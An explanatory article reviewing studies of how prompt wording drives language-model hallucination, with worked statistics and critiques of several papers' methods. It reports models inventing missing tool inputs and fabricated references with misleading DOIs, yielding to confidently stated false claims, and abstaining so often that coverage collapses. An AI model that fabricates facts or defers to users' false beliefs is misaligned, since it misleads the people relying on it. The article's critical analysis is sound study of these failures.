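Models also tend to fill in details that the user leaves out. Le Jeune and colleagues asked models to operate software tools, such as a restaurant search, and sometimes omitted information that the tool needed. The models often invented the missing value when they should not have. In a related example, the tool needed the coordinates of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the sample answer gave a point about 260 km from the town.

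### Confident users

Le Jeune and colleagues gave 17 models false claims about conspiracies, alternative medicine and other subjects, using either unsure wording ("I heard somewhere that…") or confident wording ("I firmly believe that…"). In 10 of them, the confident wording significantly reduced how often the model rejected the claim or expressed doubt, by up to 15%.

Several of the confident prompts also cited an authority, such as a clever teacher or friends who were research scientists. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the user's tone from the effect of citing an authority.

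Developers may have little incentive to correct this behaviour. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found almost no link between how highly people rated a model in head-to-head comparisons and how well it resisted misinformation. It suggests that people prefer models that don't contradict them.

### Demands for brevity

The first Phare study also compared neutral instructions with requests to answer briefly, concisely or "in a few words". On the satire-based questions, asking for brevity significantly worsened the results of 11 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. For example, a model can answer "Italy" in one word but needs a sentence to explain that the plan came from a satirical article.

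This result does not mean that short answers are generally less accurate, since a longer answer contains more claims, any of which may be wrong. A sensible compromise is to ask for a short answer but tell the model to correct any false assumption first, however many words that takes.

### Fixed numbers and obscure topics

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. Three reviews were general, and three covered digital treatments such as apps. The researchers then searched several databases for all 176 references.

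| Disorder | Invented references, general review | Invented references, digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, but 28% and 29% on the two less-studied disorders. This fits the theory that errors concentrate on rare facts. Asking a specialised question significantly increased fabrication only for binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, fabrication was lower with the specialised question, but not significantly.

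The demand for 20 references may have contributed. Linardon and colleagues report more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o's specialised review for each of the two less-studied disorders contained 13 real references, seven short of the minimum. But every prompt set the same minimum, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without it. The researchers also generated only one review per prompt, and references within one review are not independent.

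GPT-4o supplied a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent link to a publication, for 33 of the 35 invented references. Of these links, 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a working link did not prove that a reference was real.

The same problem can arise when a user asks for a fixed number of flaws. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) told a model to find exactly three flaws in its draft, to prevent an empty review. If the draft has only one flaw, the model has to invent or exaggerate two more. Freeman and colleagues concede that the model may list three stylistic issues instead of real problems.

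### Rewriting a risky prompt

The following invented prompt combines all five features:

"My professor has proved that phone apps cure body dysmorphic disorder. Give me 20 studies that confirm it, with a few words on each."

A safer version, for a chatbot with web search, is:

"Do phone apps help people with body dysmorphic disorder? Search for trials and reviews, and list only those you find, even if there are few or none. For each, give a link and quote the sentence that reports the main result. If my question assumes something false, correct it first. Explain any conflicting results in as much detail as they need."

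| Change | Cause of error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Asks whether apps help instead of stating that they cure the disorder, and invites corrections | False premise |
| Leaves out the professor's opinion | Confident assertion |
| Accepts "few or none" instead of 20 | Fixed number of items |
| Allows as much detail as the results need | Brevity |
| Requires a search, links and quotations | Obscure topic |

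The search probably matters most, because the other changes cannot supply studies that the model never learned about. The new prompt also allows for studies that found no benefit, which the original excluded.

### Separating the prompt's errors from the model's

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to measure how far hallucinations come from the prompt and how far from the model. Their measure of prompt sensitivity compares one model's hallucination rates across *n* types of prompt:

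prompt sensitivity = (1/n) × Σ |rate on each prompt type − the model's average rate|

If a model's rates on five types are 40%, 30%, 30%, 25% and 25%, its average is 30%. The rates differ from that average by 10, 0, 0, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the model's prompt sensitivity is 4 points, or 0.04.

Model variability compares the rates of *m* models on the same prompt:

model variability = (1/m) × Σ |each model's rate − the average rate of all models|

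The researchers classify each score as high or low relative to the median, which was 0.079 for prompt sensitivity and 0.057 for model variability. They call a model's errors "prompt-dominant" when prompt sensitivity is high and model variability is low, and "model-dominant" when the reverse is true. Errors have a "mixed origin" when both scores are high and are "unclassified" when both are low.

| Model | Prompt sensitivity | Model variability | Published label |
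|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed origin |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed origin |

The paper's results don't follow its method. Mistral scores below both cut-offs, so its errors should be "unclassified". The formula for model variability averages over all the models, so it gives one number per prompt, yet the paper reports one per model. If these numbers show how far each model is from the average, a model could score high because it hallucinates less than the others. DeepSeek had the highest model variability and the lowest overall hallucination rate (23%).

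The prompts are also hard to compare. The sample step-by-step prompt includes the sentence "The capital is Bern", which gives away the answer. If the other step-by-step prompts did the same, that would help explain why they had the lowest hallucination rate, 18.1%.

A more basic difficulty is that many errors depend on both the prompt and the model. A model that reliably answers questions about Swiss geography would correct the user who suggested Geneva, while another might agree. Either removing the suggestion or changing the model would prevent the error, so there is no single correct way to say how much each contributed. The rewording test described earlier is more informative because it examines each question separately and checks only whether another wording corrects the error.

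### Do the same prompts work on different models?

Models differ in which features of a prompt affect them. The significance tests that Le Jeune and colleagues report for each model divide the 17 as follows:

| | Brevity made results worse | No significant effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|
| **User's confidence made results worse** | DeepSeek V3 0324, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | DeepSeek V3, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max |
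| **No significant effect of confidence** | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

All three Claude models did worse when told to be brief but showed no significant effect of the user's confidence. Qwen 2.5 Max showed a significant effect of the user's confidence but not of the brevity instruction. A developer who removed a brevity instruction because it harmed Claude might see little benefit on Qwen. Some effects may have been too small to detect, and these models are now old, but the differences are a good reason to test a prompt again after changing models.

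Models from the same company can also fail in different ways. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek models turn written requirements into diagrams of a program's parts and their connections. DeepSeek-R1's most common error was writing diagram code that didn't match its reasoning, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was departing from the requirements. A prompt that told the model to check its code against its reasoning would therefore target R1's main weakness but miss V4-Pro's. However, the researchers examined only 20 of V4-Pro's reasoning traces.

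The effects of prompting methods also vary between models. With the sentence permitting "I don't know", Gemini still answered most questions, while Llama answered almost none. "Think step by step" helps reasoning models much less than ordinary ones. Avoiding false premises probably carries over better than any exact wording, because it removes a source of error instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction.

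### A study that reports 100% "better" answers

The industrial study by Freeman and colleagues reports an impressive figure based on weak evidence. The researchers, who work for the heating and cooling manufacturer Trane Technologies, compared five strategies with ordinary prompts, using GPT-5-chat to write the answers. The same model then judged whether each strategy's answer was better than, the same as or worse than the ordinary prompt's. They ran each strategy 100 times, then tested revised versions of four strategies in 10 runs each.

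| Strategy | Better | Same | Worse | Better in the 10-run test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt until consecutive answers are similar | 75% | 18% | 7% | 100% (replaced by self-critique) |
| Extract facts from the request, then write from them | 34% | 25% | 41% | 80% |
| Divide the task among four specialised prompts | 80% | 19% | 1% | 100% |
| Add background data about each component | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% (unchanged) |
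| Add a glossary of abbreviations | 77% | 22% | 1% | 60% |

An answer rated "better" could still contain hallucinations, because the judge model considered clarity and directness as well as accuracy. An answer could win because it was better organised, even if it contained the same error as its rival. Nobody counted false statements across the runs. A judge model may also give higher ratings to longer answers or those in its own style. The researchers randomised the order of the answers to reduce one source of bias. A person reviewed 20 of the background-data results and agreed that they were more useful, but found the judge too lenient about wordiness.

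The 100 runs also used the same task each time. In every run of the background-data strategy, for example, the model had to diagnose the same fault in an air-conditioning system. Repeating the task shows how much the answers vary, but not whether the strategy works on other faults.

The comparison for that strategy was also uneven, because the ordinary prompt contained only component codes and readings, while the enriched one explained what each component did, its normal range and what a fault would cause. The experiment shows that relevant information can help, but not that a particular way of writing prompts reduces errors.

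Ten runs are too few to measure small improvements. A strategy whose true success rate was still 80% would succeed in all ten runs about 11% of the time. A perfect score in ten runs is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 69%.

The fact-extraction strategy's recovery from 34% to 80% is harder to attribute to chance and has a plausible explanation. In the first version, the model wrote a project plan from extracted facts without seeing the original request, and often left out requirements such as security and monitoring. The revised version supplied the request again as a checklist. Anyone who splits a task into several prompts can do the same.

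Freeman and colleagues discuss most of these limits and describe their results as signals from one deployment, not general benchmarks. Others may omit these caveats when they cite the work. Rahmanian and colleagues, for example, summarise the study as showing that structured procedures produced more consistent, grounded outputs, but don't mention the judge.

### What a sound test needs

Rahmanian and colleagues' own experiment is a stronger test. They added rules targeting common errors to the prompt and compared the resulting diagrams with expert-checked reference solutions. They tested 13 cases from different fields on three models based on Qwen3. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a diagram's elements that are correct with the share of the required elements it includes, rose by 4.0 percentage points. A further review of the diagram code brought no consistent benefit.

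The four-point difference is much smaller than 100%, but it measures agreement with an outside standard. A model also can't raise its F1 score just by leaving out difficult elements. The result may not apply to other tasks or models, because it comes from only 13 cases and one family of models.

The grader should be independent of the model that writes the answers. Phare graded answers by a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is better than having one model judge itself, but all three were also among the 17 models tested.

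The baseline should differ from the new prompt only in the feature being tested, with the same questions, the same supporting information and a similar length limit. It should also be a prompt that people would use, because almost any method looks good compared with a deliberately misleading prompt.

Researchers also need to report coverage, the share of questions a model answers, alongside errors. Phare counts a refusal to discuss a false claim as a success, so a model that declined every question in that part of the test would get a perfect score. This scoring may suit a test of misinformation, but it doesn't measure whether a model still gives useful answers under a given prompt.

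A test also needs enough different questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20%, researchers need about 290 questions for each prompt, assuming each prompt gets a separate set. They could then repeat the test on several models from different companies to see whether the improvement carries over.

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Structured Reasoning*, claim success rates above 95% for a method that adds code and outside knowledge to the prompt, but two of their figures contradict each other. On one set of questions, they report that the right answer came first 99.3% of the time but was among the first five only 95.3% of the time. By their own definition, an answer in first place is also among the first five, so the second figure can't be lower than the first.

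### Does prompting cut hallucination by 20% to 60%?

A widely repeated claim is that prompting cuts hallucination by 20% to 60%. Without a named experiment, nobody can check that range, and it does not describe what a user should expect. Published results can produce similar figures for very different reasons:

| Comparison | Error rate | Relative reduction | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
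| Anh-Hoang and colleagues, misleading prompt and step-by-step prompt | 38.3% → 18.1% | 53% | The sample prompts contained a false suggestion and the right answer, respectively |
| Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini with permission to abstain | 53% → 22% | 58% | Coverage fell from 97% to 29% |
| Zong and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with I-CALM | 44% → 32% | 27% | Coverage fell from 99.9% to 71% |
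| Dhuliawala and colleagues, biographies with chain-of-verification | 44% → 29% | 35% | Facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3 |

The size of the reduction in the first comparison depends on the baseline. The five models' average hallucination rate across all prompt types was about 27%. Relative to that average, the step-by-step prompt reduced hallucination by about a third instead of half. The original reduction can also be reported as 20 percentage points, which sounds much smaller than 53%.

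The size of the reduction also depends on the denominator. With permission to abstain, GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by 88% as a share of all questions, not 58%. The model also gave only about half as many right answers, which neither percentage reflects.
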